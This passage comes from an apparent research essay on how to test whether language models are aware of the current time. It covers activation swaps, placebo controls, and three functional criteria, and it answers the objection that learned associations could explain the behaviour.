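where *x* is the list of numbers for a token, φ(*z*) is the pattern for year *z*, and *α* sets the strength. The change counts as successful if the model then completes the prompt with a year within two years of the target. How well this worked, and in which layer, depended heavily on the target year. A failure with one year or layer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks such a representation.

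To test the night effect, a researcher could take the internal values the model computes for 3:10 AM and substitute them while it processes the prompt that says 3:10 PM. If the reply then recommends waiting, those values carry the effect. The prompt's text hasn't changed, so an ordinary token effect can't explain the new reply. The swap could still disturb the calculation in an irrelevant way, so it needs its own placebo, such as substituting values from a serial number or making a random change of the same size.

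Swaps can also help to separate association from inference. The researcher would make the same swap in a prompt that states that the team's shift has just started. If the replies recommend waiting as often as they did without that fact, the internal hour acts like a bare association. If adding the fact cancels the effect of the swap, the model is combining that fact with the hour.

One internal value isn't enough to establish that a model is aware of the time, since van Adrichem and colleagues found signs that tense and the answer about the current year depend on different parts of the model. Internal methods also require access to the weights, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT models. Even a complete account of the calculation wouldn't settle which calculations count as "inference".

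### Criteria for awareness of time

We can avoid that question by defining awareness in terms of what a model does. In this functional sense, a model is aware of a stated time to the extent that it meets three criteria.

The model's answers about a deadline, a person's age and the current year must all fit the same date. A plausible false date is a good test because the model can't answer correctly by relying on its default year. The tester should count how often all the answers fit together, because a model that gets each of five answers right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right only 59% of the time. OLMo 2 would fail this test, since it gave the stated year when asked but chose verb tenses for a different year.

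The model must also draw the right conclusions from the time. Its reply should change when the time affects what is true or what the user can sensibly do, and otherwise stay the same. For example, a model that recommends waiting whenever it is night would handle the database correctly, but would wrongly tell a team starting its shift to come back in the morning.

Finally, the model must revise its estimate of the time, and everything that depends on it, when it receives better evidence. If the user adds, "Sorry, my clock was wrong, it's 3 PM", the model should drop its advice to wait until morning. Weak evidence should have less effect than strong evidence. Gemini 3 had trouble with this when it treated correct search results from 2026 as a simulation.

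One objection is that a model that had learned enough associations could meet all three criteria without ever working out what a time implies. Training text describes nurses and security guards who start work at night, characters in novels who are awake at 3 AM, and people who correct a wrong clock, so the model could have learned a suitable response to each situation.

This is a fair criticism for familiar situations such as the night shift. But separate associations would have to cover every combination of facts, and 24 hours, 20 work schedules, 20 time zones and 50 kinds of request make 480,000 combinations. A tester can also invent rules that no training text is likely to contain. For example, a prompt could describe a research station with a 30-hour day, where the crew sleeps from hour 11 to hour 19, and ask at hour 13 whether to phone the engineer. Changing the sleeping hours to 20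 through 28 should reverse the answer. An association with the number 13 can't produce both answers, because the number is the same in both prompts.

The objection could be extended to more general associations, such as one between sleeping hours and not phoning people. But to apply that association, the model still has to determine whether hour 13 falls within the sleeping hours in the prompt. If it does this reliably for new schedules, its associations are performing the inference. Whether to keep calling them associations is a question about the mechanism and doesn't affect how far anyone can rely on the model's answers.
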